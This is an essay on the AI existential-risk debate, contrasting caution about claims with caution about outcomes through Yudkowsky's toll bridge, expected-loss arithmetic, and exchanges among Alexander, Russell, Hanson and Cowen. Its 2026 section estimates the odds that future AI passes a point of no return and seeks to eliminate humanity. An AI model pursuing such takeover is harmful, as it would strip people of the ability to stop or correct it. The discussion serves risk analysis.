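# Two kinds of caution: Scott Alexander and the AI risk debate

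## The two meanings of caution and what is known of the post

People who argue about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) often call for caution, and they mean two different things by it. Caution about claims means withholding belief in a surprising claim until the evidence for it is strong, as a physicist does when she waits for a second laboratory to repeat a strange reading before believing it. Caution about outcomes means taking precautions against a bad outcome that may well not happen, as a driver does when he wears a seat belt on a ten-minute trip, fully expecting to arrive unhurt.

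The two kinds of caution usually don't need to be distinguished, but with AI they can lead to opposite recommendations. One example is the claim that machines more capable than people could wipe out humanity within a few decades. This would be an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. It is also an extraordinary claim, one that conflicts with past experience and so starts with a low probability. Someone who is cautious about accepting claims will doubt it, and may see no reason to change any plans while the doubt lasts. People who are cautious about outcomes will want safety research, testing or a slower pace well before anyone knows whether the claim is true. They think the doubter is gambling with other people's lives, while the doubter finds them credulous.

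### Scott Alexander and the missing post

Scott Alexander is the pseudonym of an American psychiatrist and blogger, born in 1984. According to a biography on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, he studied philosophy before medicine and also wrote for LessWrong, a community blog, at first under the name Yvain. His own blog, Slate Star Codex, closed in 2020, and its successor, Astral Codex Ten, opened the following year. Crawford (2021), in a beginner's guide to his writing, said he had written over 1,500 posts. Many of them give explicit probabilities. Every January he published a list of predictions with a percentage on each, and every year he graded the old list. For 2019 he gave a 40% chance that the House of Representatives would impeach Donald Trump, which it did that December.

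A 2019 Slate Star Codex post is supposedly titled "Two Kinds of Caution", but neither the post nor any page quoting it has turned up. If the post exists, its argument is unknown. The title is absent from the mid-January to early February 2019 episodes of the Astral Codex Ten Podcast, which carries the blog's posts as audio, but those episodes cover only a few weeks, so the post may still exist. Alexander's documented writing on caution and AI comes later, from a 2020 Slate Star Codex review of Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible* to Astral Codex Ten's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* in 2024.

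The distinction does not depend on the missing post. Other people drew it, and the first kind of caution, caution about claims, is a familiar rule of scientific reasoning.

### How much evidence a surprising claim needs

Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, makes caution about claims exact. The new odds equal the starting odds multiplied by how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. If a claim starts at a probability of 1 in 1,000, evidence with a ratio of ten raises it to about 1%. Reaching even odds would take a ratio of about a thousand. So the physicist with the strange reading is right to wait, even if the instrument is good.

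*Red teaming existential risk from AI*, an essay on the EA Forum, borrows from insurance to argue that any estimate of the threat from technology, including AI, should start from zero. Actuaries work from base rates, the frequency with which something has happened before, and the base rate of human extinction is zero. The essay concedes that the past can tell us only so much about the future, which is a large concession. A starting probability of exactly zero can never rise, because zero multiplied by any strength of evidence is still zero. The record also could not have looked different, since no species survives to count its own extinction. The argument therefore supports a low starting estimate but does not establish how low it should be.

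A better reason for doubt is the kind of evidence on offer. One reader, commenting on Bensinger's *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk disagreements in ML* (2023), proposed that many machine-learning researchers have a "conservative epistemology", meaning that they doubt abstract theoretical arguments can establish strong conclusions without more directly relevant data. This distrust has a sound basis in arithmetic. If an argument needs five independent steps and each is 80% likely to hold, the probability that all five hold is only 33%. But a 33% chance of catastrophe would still be alarming, and the conclusion could be true for other reasons even if one of the steps failed.

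Disputes of this sort tend to become arguments about the burden of proof, meaning which side must supply evidence and which side's view stands by default. A reader of Astral Codex Ten called this "null hypothesis football", after the statistical term for an assumption that stands until the data overturn it. One side assumes that the risk is zero until somebody proves danger, and the other could as easily demand proof of safety. Neither default is an estimate of the risk. A technology with a 5% chance of causing a disaster has not been shown to be either dangerous or safe, and someone still has to decide what to do about that chance.

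### Yudkowsky's toll bridge

The earliest known statement of the distinction appears in Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), in a passage that Bensinger reproduces. Yudkowsky was one of the first writers to treat the control of advanced AI as a technical problem. By "Friendly" AI he meant, roughly, AI that stays benevolent towards people. He wrote that the conservative assumption in futurism is not necessarily the conservative assumption in designing Friendly AI, and added: "Often, the two are diametric opposites."

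Alexander illustrates the two meanings with a toll bridge. To be conservative, the builders assume that half as many people as expected will drive across when they forecast revenue, but that ten times as many will, most of them in fifteen-ton trucks, when they design the structure.

If the best forecast is 10,000 vehicles a day, the lender plans on 5,000 and the engineer on 100,000. A truck of that size weighs about ten times as much as a car, so the engineer allows for more than fifty times the expected weight of traffic. The two can hold the same beliefs about how many cars will come and still depart from the forecast in opposite directions, because different errors hurt them. The lender welcomes extra tolls, but the loan goes bad if there are too few. The engineer would rather waste money on too much concrete than use too little and have the bridge collapse with people on it.

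The bridge is a slightly awkward example of caution about claims, because the lender's low figure is itself a precaution. A commenter on Bensinger's essay noticed this and suggested a single meaning of "conservative" that covers both figures, which is giving the worst case its due weight in a decision. On that reading, Yudkowsky was warning against using a futurist's forecast as an engineer's design limit. The futurist may pick a modest number because it is less embarrassing if the forecast fails, but a modest number is dangerous as a design limit.

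Yudkowsky applied this to AI by comparing two systems. One controls road traffic and depends on people. The other acts independently and has strong nanotechnology, which here means the ability to build powerful machinery from the molecular scale up. He gave two reasons why designers should lean towards assuming the more powerful and independent system.

His first reason is that safety carries over more easily from powerful roles to limited ones than the reverse. An AI that remains Friendly when it has nanotechnology will probably remain Friendly when put in charge of traffic lights, but good behaviour at the traffic lights gives much less assurance about nanotechnology. He compares this to bridges, where a minivan can cross one built for tanks but a tank cannot safely cross one built for minivans. His other reason is that the stronger system could affect billions of people and the whole future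 of humanity, while the traffic controller is responsible for the lives of a few million drivers and pedestrians.

The reasoning about stakes is hard to fault as far as it goes. Whether safety carries over is more of an empirical question, which depends on how AI systems work. A bridge that can hold the heaviest load can hold every lighter one because loads lie on a single scale. AI systems may not line up so neatly, and Yudkowsky himself said only that the claim was likely. Still, neither reason requires anyone to expect nanotechnology. A designer could think it improbable and accept the whole passage, just as the engineer does not expect 100,000 vehicles.

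The bridge example does not show how large a safety margin should be. Engineers allow for ten times the expected traffic but not ten thousand times, because at some point the extra strength costs more than it is worth. Finding that point requires the probability of a collapse, the loss it would cause and the price of the extra strength.

### When a precaution pays

The expected loss from a risk is the probability of the bad outcome multiplied by how bad it would be. Call the probability p and the loss L, so that the expected loss is p × L. A precaution costs C and removes a share r of the risk. It pays when

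p × r × L > C.

If the loss is 1,000 and a precaution that halves the risk costs 10 in the same unit, the precaution is worth taking at a probability of 5%, because it reduces the expected loss by 0.05 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 25. At 1% it reduces the expected loss by only 5, so it is not worth taking. The break-even probability is C / (r × L) = 10 / (0.5 × 1,000) = 2%.

| Probability of the bad outcome | Expected loss removed | Cost | Net gain |
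|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2.5 | 10 | −7.5 |
| 1% | 5 | 10 | −5 |
| 2% | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 5% | 25 | 10 | 15 |
| 20% | 100 | 10 | 90 |

At 5%, the disaster probably won't happen, and the precaution will probably look like wasted money in hindsight. But someone who insures against twenty unrelated risks of this kind spends 200 and avoids 500 of loss on average, even though about nineteen of the disasters never happen. A disaster can therefore be worth preparing for even if it probably won't happen. The decision depends on whether its probability is above or below the break-even point, and people who disagree widely about AI may be on the same side of that point. With these numbers, a forecaster who puts the risk at 4% and another who puts it at 60% should both buy the precaution.

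Evidence about p still matters, especially near the threshold. Two forecasters at 1% and 3% nearly agree, yet they should act differently when the threshold lies between their estimates. The physicist's kind of caution is needed here, because if the 3% estimate rests on a weak argument that justifies only 1%, the precaution is a mistake.

Finding out more can also be worth paying for. Suppose a decision-maker thinks the true probability is equally likely to be 1% or 9%. The average is 5%, so buying the precaution at once brings an expected net gain of 15. If a study first settled which figure is right, the decision-maker would skip the precaution at 1% and buy it at 9%, for an average gain of 17.5. The study is therefore worth up to 2.5, but only if the answer arrives in time. A precaution with a long lead time may have to start before the study ends.

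A sceptic can also object on grounds other than probability. A person may accept the 5% and the loss of 1,000 and still reject the precaution because it would not work well enough. If it removes a tenth of the risk instead of half, it saves 5 and costs 10. The cost may also be higher than its advocates admit. Slowing down a useful technology delays benefits such as medical treatments, and that delay belongs in C as much as any research budget does. Someone who objects on these grounds has not shown too little caution about outcomes.

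The formula is risky to use when L is enormous, as it is for extinction. Raising the loss from 1,000 to 1,000,000 lowers the break-even probability from 2% to 0.002%, or one in 50,000. Nobody can estimate the chance of an unprecedented event that precisely, and a clever enough story about a large enough disaster would seem to justify almost any expense. Bensinger avoided this argument when he restated the distinction in 2023. He wrote that an AI catastrophe would not deserve major attention if it were very unlikely, because other technologies and other routes to collapse compete for the same attention.

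His reason can also be expressed in the arithmetic. Money and effort spent on one danger are not available for another, so a precaution that passes the test may still be a worse choice than another. With a limited budget, it makes sense to rank precautions by expected loss removed per unit of cost, (p × r × L) / C. The example at 5% scores 2.5. A precaution that scores 4 should come first, even if it guards against a smaller disaster.

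## Alexander's arguments about caution and AI from 2020

### Preparing for a distant danger

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the leading textbook on AI, argued in *Human Compatible* (2019) that machines more capable than people could be a serious danger. Some of his colleagues thought such machines were too far off to matter, and Andrew Ng, another prominent researcher, compared the worry to fearing overpopulation on Mars. Russell asked these sceptics to imagine that astronomers had found a large asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069. He argued that nobody would wait until 2068 to start work, because it would be impossible to know in advance how long a defence would take. In *Book Review*, posted on Slate Star Codex on 30 January 2020, Alexander praised Russell for applying common sense to a debate full of clever reasons not to worry.

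The asteroid is an argument for caution about outcomes, particularly about when to begin preparing. Alexander had made a similar distinction in an earlier Slate Star Codex post on a survey of AI researchers. He wrote that people can believe AI will come soon and be perfectly safe, or that it is a long way off and preparation is already urgent.

But everyone in Russell's story already accepts that the asteroid exists. The economist Robin Hanson, in Overcoming Bias' *Russell’s Human Compatible*, objected that nobody has seen anything so definite in the case of AI. He thought the AI warning was closer to saying that some unknown "thing" will affect us in some unknown way, and that we will know a lot more a decade beforehand. He compared it to a warning about nuclear weapons in the year 1500, "way too early to do much useful", and advised building up general resources and waiting. In AI Impacts'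 *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he similarly said that AI would deserve a fair bit of effort at some point, but probably not yet.

Hanson mostly doubts that early work would achieve anything. A person in 1500 who was certain that nuclear weapons were coming could still have done little about them. The weak point in his argument is the decade of notice, since waiting works only if people recognise when that decade has begun and ten years is long enough.

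Alexander ended his discussion of the debate with a quotation from Russell's book. In it, the "skeptics" would set "a couple of bright people" to work on the preliminary problems, without panicking or trying to ban AI research. The "believers" would not panic or try to ban research either, but they insist on the couple of bright people. Alexander added, "I couldn't have put it better myself," as a joke, because Russell was quoting him. The words come from the Slate Star Codex post *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, which readers were already discussing on 22 May 2015. Future of Life Institute's *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI* (2015) repeated them two days later, and Russell credited Alexander when he used them.

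The 2015 post also gives the example of Yann LeCun, then head of Facebook's AI laboratory and probably the most vocal sceptic, who combined the two kinds of caution by doubting the claim but supporting the precaution. He said that even if an AI uprising was very unlikely and very far away, people should still "design precautionary measures". Such agreement is easy when the precaution takes little effort, but Hanson pointed out that Russell was asking for much more than a couple of bright people. Russell wanted the whole field to stop building machines that pursue fixed objectives and to build machines that infer what people want. LeCun could reject that without changing his mind about anything he said in 2015.

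Later in the 2020 review, Alexander was also cautious about claims made by his own side. Russell had made his case sound normal by starting with harms that the press already blamed on AI, such as deepfakes and social media algorithms that radicalise the young. Alexander thought the evidence for several of these was poor. He worried that in 2040 people would say that AI scientists used to panic about deepfakes, and ask why anyone should believe them now. He argued that a far-off catastrophe can be easier to defend than a modest claim about the present, just as runaway warming in a hundred years is likelier than 75 degrees in San Francisco tomorrow when the forecast is 59. He partly dismissed the worry about credibility, since society rarely punishes people for having been wrong. One reader, Zack M. Davis, replied that credibility was not the only thing at stake. Writers who replace the arguments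 that actually persuaded them with more convenient ones, he said, deny their audience the chance to weigh the real arguments against everything else it knows.

### Cowen and the Safe Uncertainty Fallacy

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, argued for pressing ahead with AI in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, posted on his blog, Marginal Revolution, on 27 March 2023. The Free Press also ran the text as *There Is No Turning Back on AI*. Cowen began by observing that most living Americans have known only physical safety and have never experienced truly radical technological change. In his view, they have been living in a bubble "outside of history", which AI is likely to end.

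Cowen then argued that nobody can foresee what such a change will bring. When the printing press and fossil fuels were new, nobody had much idea of their consequences, and he thought today's experts could do no better with AI. He also thought that reasoning about the far future is biased towards gloom. It is easier to describe how everything is destroyed than how a complicated new world would hold together, so the longer people argue about it, the more pessimistic they become. He called extinction by AI a distant possibility, like every other specific future, and did not think that ranking it alongside the others showed much. He argued that fire and printing turned out well on balance, so society should "take the plunge".

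Much of this is caution about claims. The point about gloom is a good one because it gives a reason to distrust a long argument for doom even when no single step looks wrong.

Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* on Astral Codex Ten ("MR" is Marginal Revolution). He accused Cowen of reasoning that because the outcome is very uncertain, things will be fine, and called this mistake the Safe Uncertainty Fallacy. Cowen concluded that we should go ahead, which could be right even if the danger is real, and the words "it'll be fine" are Alexander's. Alexander admitted that he had trouble finding the strong version of Cowen's case, and tried three possibilities.

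Perhaps Cowen meant that things very rarely kill humanity, so the estimate should stay low without strong evidence. Alexander asked readers to imagine a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. There is no record of earlier starships to consult, so nobody knows what would happen, and nobody would be reassured by that. AI presents the same problem, because the base rate depends on what one counts. Counting about a hundred major inventions since agriculture, none of which wiped out humanity, gives a base rate of about 0%. Counting about a dozen occasions on which a more intelligent human-like species replaced its predecessor gives about 100%. The second count is weaker than it looks, because a species that gradually evolves into another has not been exterminated. But Alexander needed to show only that a base rate requires an argument and that Cowen had not given one.

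Cowen may instead have meant that extinction is only one of many possible futures, so it must be unlikely. By that reasoning, one could list a hundred outcomes for the starship, from traders to missionaries to an empty hulk, and give each a 1% chance. Alexander objected that the outcomes on such a list are not equally likely or equally specific, and that inventing more harmless stories does not make anyone safer.

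The remaining possibility was that an unproven danger counts as no danger. Alexander compared this to the start of the coronavirus pandemic, when he remembered doctors saying there was no evidence that the virus spread between people. Nobody had yet studied the question, but the doctors treated the lack of evidence as a reason not to act.

Alexander put the probability of extinction from AI at 33% and asked Cowen for his own estimate. He added that total uncertainty about a statement should mean a probability of 50%, so anyone who gives another number needs a specific case for it. This rule has the same flaw as the list of a hundred outcomes, because the result depends on how the possibilities are divided, and ignorance alone can't settle that. Extinction gets 50% if the only alternative is "no extinction", but 33% if the alternatives are stagnation and prosperity. Alexander's demand for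 a specific case is still reasonable, but it applies to his own 33% as well.

A reader of Astral Codex Ten defended ignoring unsupported dangers with a joke from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. A fleet of Vogon warships might be on its way to demolish Earth, and rapidly building advanced AI might be our only hope. The reader asked whether we should take the chance, since there is no evidence that this is false. The joke shows that imaginary dangers can be used to justify any policy, including speed. It helps Cowen only if the case for AI risk is as empty as the case for Vogons, and the two sides disagreed about that. A contributor to *Response to Tyler Cowen’s Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, a LessWrong discussion, thought it plainly was not. The contributor argued that engineers can predict that a certain reactor design might melt down without being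 able to predict the long-run effects of nuclear power, and that some arguments about AI are similarly technical.

In *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, posted in May, Cowen (2023) announced an interview in which he said the worriers needed to make a more convincing case. He also thought they were too willing to reduce freedom and empower the state over a risk that was far from certain. The first complaint puts the burden of proof back on the worriers and does not answer Alexander's starship example. The second is stronger, because lost freedom is one of the drawbacks of the precaution.

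### Staking everything on one bet

Alexander also argued in 2023 that technology is usually a good bet but that nobody should stake everything on a single bet. The arithmetic of gambling supports him. Suppose a coin lands heads 75% of the time and a bet on heads pays even money. A gambler who stakes everything on each flip multiplies his money by 1.5 per flip on average, so after ten flips the average result is about 58 times what he started with. That average comes entirely from the roughly 6% of gamblers who win all ten flips (0.75¹⁰), and the rest lose everything.

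A gambler who stakes a fraction f of his money each time keeps playing after a loss. If the probability of winning is p, his long-run growth depends on

p × ln(1 + f) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − f),

which is highest at f = 2p − 1. This is the Kelly criterion for an even-money bet. For this coin it recommends staking half, and his money then grows by about 14% per flip in the long run. The coin is just as favourable for both gamblers, and only the size of the stake differs.

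Most inventions resemble the smaller stake. A bad drug or a badly built power station can kill many people, but the survivors learn from it and try again. The argument assumes that AI is different because one failure could leave no chance to try again. It also assumes that declining the bet is reasonably safe and that a smaller stake is available, which for AI would mean something like slower development with testing along the way.

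A reader of Astral Codex Ten objected that the answer depends on the odds. At a 50% chance of a killer AI, opposing the research makes sense. If the chance is one in a million, and nuclear war has a 10% chance of destroying civilisation this century, AI should not influence the decision at all. The formula cannot settle this, because it rules out staking everything at any probability of loss above zero, and nobody lives that way. Someone still has to estimate the risk, although the formula can explain why a good record with earlier technologies does not justify risking everything on the next one.

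### The drug dose and repeated warnings

Alexander returned to the credibility of warnings in *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* (2024), published on Astral Codex Ten. In his example, someone wants to take a drug that nobody has shown to be safe. An adviser tells him not to, but he takes 100 mg and is fine. The adviser warns against each higher dose, but he takes 250 mg and then 500 mg without harm. He decides the adviser is a fraud who has been wrong three times, so he takes 1,000 mg and dies.

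The adviser said only that 100 mg might kill, and a dose with a 20% chance of killing leaves the patient unharmed four times out of five. Survival is still some evidence, but what it means depends on what one believed at the start. Suppose the lethal dose, if there is one, is equally likely to be 100, 250, 500, 1,000 or 2,000 mg. A worried observer starts out 90% sure that one of these doses is lethal, and a doubtful observer only 10% sure.

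| Highest dose survived | Worried: drug is harmless | Worried: next dose kills | Doubtful: drug is harmless | Doubtful: next dose kills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 18% | 90% | 2% |
| 100 mg | 12% | 22% | 92% | 2% |
| 250 mg | 16% | 28% | 94% | 2% |
| 500 mg | 22% | 39% | 96% | 2% |

After three safe doses, the worried observer is twice as confident that the drug is harmless. He is also twice as afraid of the next dose, because fewer doses remain that could be the lethal one, if there is one. Both changes are correct, but the patient noticed only the first. He treated the three safe doses as if they had refuted the adviser, when each was only weak evidence.

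The doubtful observer has seen the same three doses and still gives the next one only a 2% chance of being dangerous. Several readers of Astral Codex Ten made roughly this objection. Every substance is harmful in some quantity, so the drug in Alexander's example must have a lethal dose. Fidel Castro's death, another of his examples, was also bound to happen eventually. But people disagree about whether AI has a dangerous level at all. In the argument Alexander attributed to his opponents, safety advocates worried about AI systems trained with 10²³ computing operations and then about 10²⁴, both of which turned out to be safe, and now they are worried about 10²⁵. One reader said Alexander's conclusion follows only for someone who already believes that AI must become dangerous at some number of operations.

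The objection is right about the example, but the argument Alexander was attacking still fails. Three safe doses are also weak evidence for the doubtful observer, who was already confident before the first dose. Another reader defended Alexander on this point and said that a forecast of danger at a stated amount of computing would be false if that amount was reached and nothing happened. Somebody else asked for the name of anyone who had made such a forecast and been wrong.

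A reader gave an example of how the passage of time can count against a repeated warning. Someone is 99% sure that an event will happen within 1,000 days and thinks each day is equally likely. One day without the event should barely change that person's confidence. After 990 such days, the chance that it will still happen is about 50%, because an event that was really coming would almost certainly have come by then. In what seems to be his own reply, Alexander made the same point about Castro. If Castro lived to 110, the idea that he was immortal would still be very unlikely, but if he lived to 150, it would deserve serious thought.

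Both answers rely on a schedule. Mortality tables show roughly when people die, but no such table exists for AI. Another reader pointed out that it isn't clear what to measure, since the danger might depend on time, computing power or the amount of training data. Someone who warns about AI can still choose a measure and spread their probability over it in advance. Otherwise, they can always say the danger will come with the next model, and no observation will ever count heavily against them.

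It also helps to look for milder harm first. A reader noted that old people in average health seldom die without warning, since a fatal cancer can usually be detected months ahead, so a clean examination is good evidence that someone will survive the next month. The view that dangerous AI will cause smaller disasters before a large one can be checked in the same way. If someone instead expects AI to behave well until it is too late to stop, its good behaviour is very little evidence about whether he is right. His view may be correct, but it needed stronger evidence to begin with.

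### His probabilities in 2026

Alexander (2026), in *My AI Opinions*, posted on 11 June, defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He estimated a 25% chance that it would arrive by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. Part of the remaining 25% covers the possibility that he is "fundamentally wrong about everything". He also estimated an even chance of reaching a point of no return within ten years of AGI, after which humans would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them.

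If companies pursued safety only as far as normal corporate incentives encouraged, Alexander saw a 50% chance that the first AIs past that point would want to eliminate humanity. Given what companies are actually doing, he put it at 20%. If that does not happen, he sees a 30% chance of some other permanent loss, such as a lasting tyranny or a war on the way. The total is 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.30 = 44%, so the often-quoted 20% is less than half of the existential risk he describes.

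Readers of Astral Codex Ten tried to turn the numbers into bets. One argued that if AGI arrived in 2027, knowledge-work employment would collapse by the end of that year, and offered odds of three to one. Others replied that Alexander had separately estimated how long AI would take to spread through workplaces. He gave a 25% chance that it would do half of knowledge-work jobs within three years of AGI, so on his figures the chance of both happening by about 2030 is roughly 6%. They were right, but this leaves few ways to test the forecast early. Readers even disagreed about whether Fable, one of Anthropic's models, already met his definition of AGI.

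He thinks there is an even chance of a "warning shot" before the point of no return, and by this he means an AI disaster or near-disaster that frightens people as much as the September 11 attacks did. This estimate is unusually clear, but it has the same difficulty, because the lack of a warning shot would be only modest evidence against him.

The largest change since 2015 is in Alexander's recommendations. In 2015 he agreed "whole-heartedly" that people who demand bans on AI research are idiots. On Astral Codex Ten in 2026 he called himself a nervous but committed supporter of activism for a pause. The pause he supports is closer to an agreed slowdown, in which the United States and China monitor each other's data centres and researchers test each generation of AI before release. He gives a 40% chance that the two countries will agree to a well-designed version in time. A higher estimate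 of the danger did not drive the change, since he put the chance of extinction at 33% in 2023 and puts it lower now.

Alexander is nervous about a pause because a badly designed one could give the lead to countries that do not pause, or use up public concern without slowing AI much. He also sees dangers in waiting. He guesses that over a 30-year pause, there is a 5% chance that humanity destroys itself with biological weapons, 5% with nuclear weapons and 5% through social decline.

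If those three risks are independent and all come from the delay, the chance of surviving the pause is about 86%. To break even on extinction alone, the pause would have to cut the danger from AI from 20% to about 7%, which is a large reduction. If the other permanent losses also count, it would have to cut the total from 44% to about 35%. Alexander's case for a long pause therefore depends heavily on the pause preventing outcomes such as dictatorship, which is one of his stated reasons for it. A five-year pause at the same yearly risk would lower the chance of survival by only about 2.5 percentage points, and he calls pauses of that length "no-brainers".

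## Objections to the distinction and replies, 2023 to 2026

Rob Bensinger works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. In *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk disagreements in ML*, he was puzzled that many machine-learning researchers said in surveys that they saw a serious chance of disaster, yet the field carried on as if all would be well until there was overwhelming evidence to the contrary. He used Yudkowsky's toll bridge to explain this, and thought the researchers were confusing "conservative" predictions with conservative decisions. A researcher who predicts modest effects from AI sounds sober and may think that is caution enough, but anyone who builds the technology on the strength of that prediction is "gambling the future" on its being right.

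One of Alexander's readers used invented numbers to show how someone could believe in a 10% chance of catastrophe and still prefer to sound calm. If only reputation matters, an alarmist will probably look foolish in five years, and one who is right will get no credit because nobody will survive. On that basis, the reader scored alarm at −4.4 and calm at +0.8. The answer changes if speaking up can affect events. If it raises the chance of a serious response from 2% to 2.5%, and such a response would save humanity one time in five, speaking up adds 0.10 × 0.005 × 0.20, or 0.01%, to the chance of survival. The reader thought this far more important than embarrassment.

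### What researchers say they believe

Bensinger relied on a mid-2022 survey by AI Impacts of people who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. Of the respondents, 48% gave at least a 10% chance that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". Bensinger first described this group as 48% of researchers. A reader objected that AI Impacts had contacted about 4,271 people and received 738 responses, some of them partial. The response rate was 17%, and worried researchers were probably more willing to take part. Another reader recalled that the organisers had tried to describe the survey neutrally, but agreed that Bensinger's wording was a mistake. Bensinger changed it to make clear he was reporting a survey.

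The correction matters because 48% of 738 is about 354 people, or 8% of those contacted. The true share could in principle be anywhere from 8%, if none of the people who didn't respond agreed, to 91%, if they all did. Neither extreme is plausible, but the survey alone cannot narrow the range much.

The latest survey with comparable questions appears to be AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), which had 2,778 respondents. On the question Bensinger had quoted, 38% gave a probability of at least 10%, and up to 51% did on other wordings. The median estimate was about 5%, according to AlexChalk (2025), in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* Good outcomes seemed more likely than bad ones to 68% of respondents, but nearly half of these optimists gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of at least 5%.

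*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) still used the 2023 answers as its human benchmark when it put the same question to 241 language models. The models learned from human writing, so their 10% does not independently support the researchers' figures.

These probabilities seem to have little effect on what researchers worry about. In a 2024 University College London poll of more than 4,200 AI researchers, 54% said AI had more benefits than risks and only 9% said the reverse (Tech Brew, 2025). Only 3% named existential risk as their biggest worry about AI. Bensinger would see this as confusion between the two kinds of caution. The reader who had proposed a "conservative epistemology" suspected instead that the probabilities researchers gave were not really beliefs, and that many do not seriously consider extinction but will give a percentage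 if asked. The reader thought the distinction better suited to the start of the COVID pandemic, when experts said they lacked evidence that masks worked and did not recommend wearing them as a precaution.

The 3% figure does not show which of these readings is right. A researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about misinformation, which is already here. Asking researchers what should be done is more relevant. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported a new survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development.

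### Whether careful forecasts leave anything to act on

Another of Bensinger's readers doubted that a properly cautious forecaster would ever arrive at 10%, because rules of thumb such as "existential catastrophes never happened before" and "novel technologies always plateau" would lead to a far lower number. The reader could not picture someone starting at 50%, lowering it to 10% because the idea sounds crazy, and then deciding that all was well. If this is right, researchers who carry on as normal are not confusing the two kinds of caution, because their caution about the claim leaves a probability too small to act on.

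Bensinger replied that people use "conservative" to mean either forecasting rigorously or assuming without argument that everything will stay normal, which he called "pseudo-conservatism". He saw no reason for rigour to lead to numbers far below 10%. He cited a 2021 survey of researchers working on long-term AI topics at a few organisations, including OpenAI and DeepMind, in which 91% gave at least a 10% chance that AI would drastically reduce the value of the future. This is weak support, because people who choose such work are likely to be worried already. One critic compared it to polling specialists in the philosophy of religion to find out whether philosophers believe in God. But the sceptical reader's rules of thumb are also weak. Even if technologies always plateau, AI could do so below human ability or far above it.

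The reader was right that the two kinds of caution are not independent, because judging how cautious to be about outcomes requires a probability, which depends on how cautious one is about claims. A forecaster who starts at 10% and lowers that estimate because predictions about technology tend to be overdramatic may end up below the break-even point, which was 2% in the earlier example.

Estimates fall on both sides of that line. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), in figures updated to March 2026, gives the average forecast on the prediction site Metaculus as a 5% chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with AI contributing about 3 percentage points. It lists Yann LeCun's estimate as below 0.01%.

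The reader also asked how to balance a discount for drama against a safety margin. In an expected-loss calculation, only the discount should change the probability. The size of the loss already justifies a margin, so raising the probability as well would count the same danger twice. The reader correctly noted that treating a 10% risk as 10% is hardly worst-case thinking. Bensinger's request was therefore modest, because he was asking people to act on the estimates they already had.

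### Long arguments and little observation

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume held that people learn what causes what only from experience. Nobody has experience of a machine more capable than humanity, so a follower of Hume will distrust any confident account of what it would do. In his essay "Of Commerce", Hume warned against connecting "too long a chain of consequences together", because something is sure to upset the reasoning. Cowen's doubts about foreseeing the effects of new technology belong to the same tradition.

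One sceptical forecaster also argued that, for AI in particular, much of the case for danger dates from the 2000s, when writers imagined systems quite unlike today's neural networks, so ideas such as a machine's drive for world domination may not apply to current systems. The forecaster also distrusted reasoning about extremes, because even if an arbitrarily capable machine may well be dangerous, this does not show that the next few generations will be.

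The forecaster used the land value tax as an example of a neat argument built on a loose concept. In theory the tax distorts nobody's decisions because the supply of land is fixed, but the theory leaves out that somebody has to measure what the bare land is worth. Arguments about AI may have similar gaps that nobody will notice until the systems exist.

Another worry was that people who find AI doom absurd seldom spend years refuting it, so newcomers hear a polished case for it and only offhand objections. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts, though highly skilled in machine learning, had limited exposure to the core concepts of AI safety. Readers worried about AI risk will conclude that the experts are uninformed, but sceptical forecasters could answer that people who find the concepts unconvincing stop reading about them.

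Such doubts can lower an estimate only so far. A person's probability today should equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold after seeing more evidence. Someone who sees a 10% chance that future evidence will justify a 5% risk must therefore already put the risk at 0.5% or more (0.10 × 0.05). Distrust of long arguments also applies to long arguments that AI will be safe. The sceptical forecaster still put the chance of doom at around 10%, and thought the gap between that and much higher figures made little practical difference, except that it favoured bunkers and other protections against many kinds of disaster.

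Hume's followers can also support experiments on real AI systems before anyone settles the theory. But the evidence may come too late. Anthropic, which favours this experimental approach, has warned that some of the most frightening problems might appear only once AI is very advanced. Bensinger, using a comparison from Yudkowsky, similarly argued that early signs of danger will be like smoke under a door, always open to dispute, and that people who wait for an alarm that makes it respectable to act may wait too long.

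Martin (2026) wrote in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that a series of incidents and new warnings from researchers had brought the "once-abstract risk" of self-improving AI to the centre of public debate. Incidents are good evidence about present systems, but drawing conclusions about extinction from them still takes an argument of the kind Hume distrusted, even if it is shorter than before.

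### Pascal's mugging

Pascal's mugging is a thought experiment named after Blaise Pascal, who argued that even a small chance of an infinite reward makes it worth believing in God. An unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to repay you tomorrow by magic. You put the chance that he is telling the truth at one in a quadrillion, so he promises you the value of a hundred quadrillion wallets. The expected return is now a hundred wallets, so if you decide by multiplying probability by value, you should hand yours over. If you become more doubtful, he can promise more.

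Threats work the same way, since someone can always imagine a loss large enough to pass the expected-loss test. One of Bensinger's readers reported a common complaint that preparing for an AI that invents nanotechnology is like worrying that a bridge will make its traffic a million times faster. Another reader pointed out that bridge engineers know their worst case, which is heavy trucks standing bumper to bumper in every lane. Nobody knows the corresponding limit for AI, so the comparison doesn't show when to stop imagining something worse.

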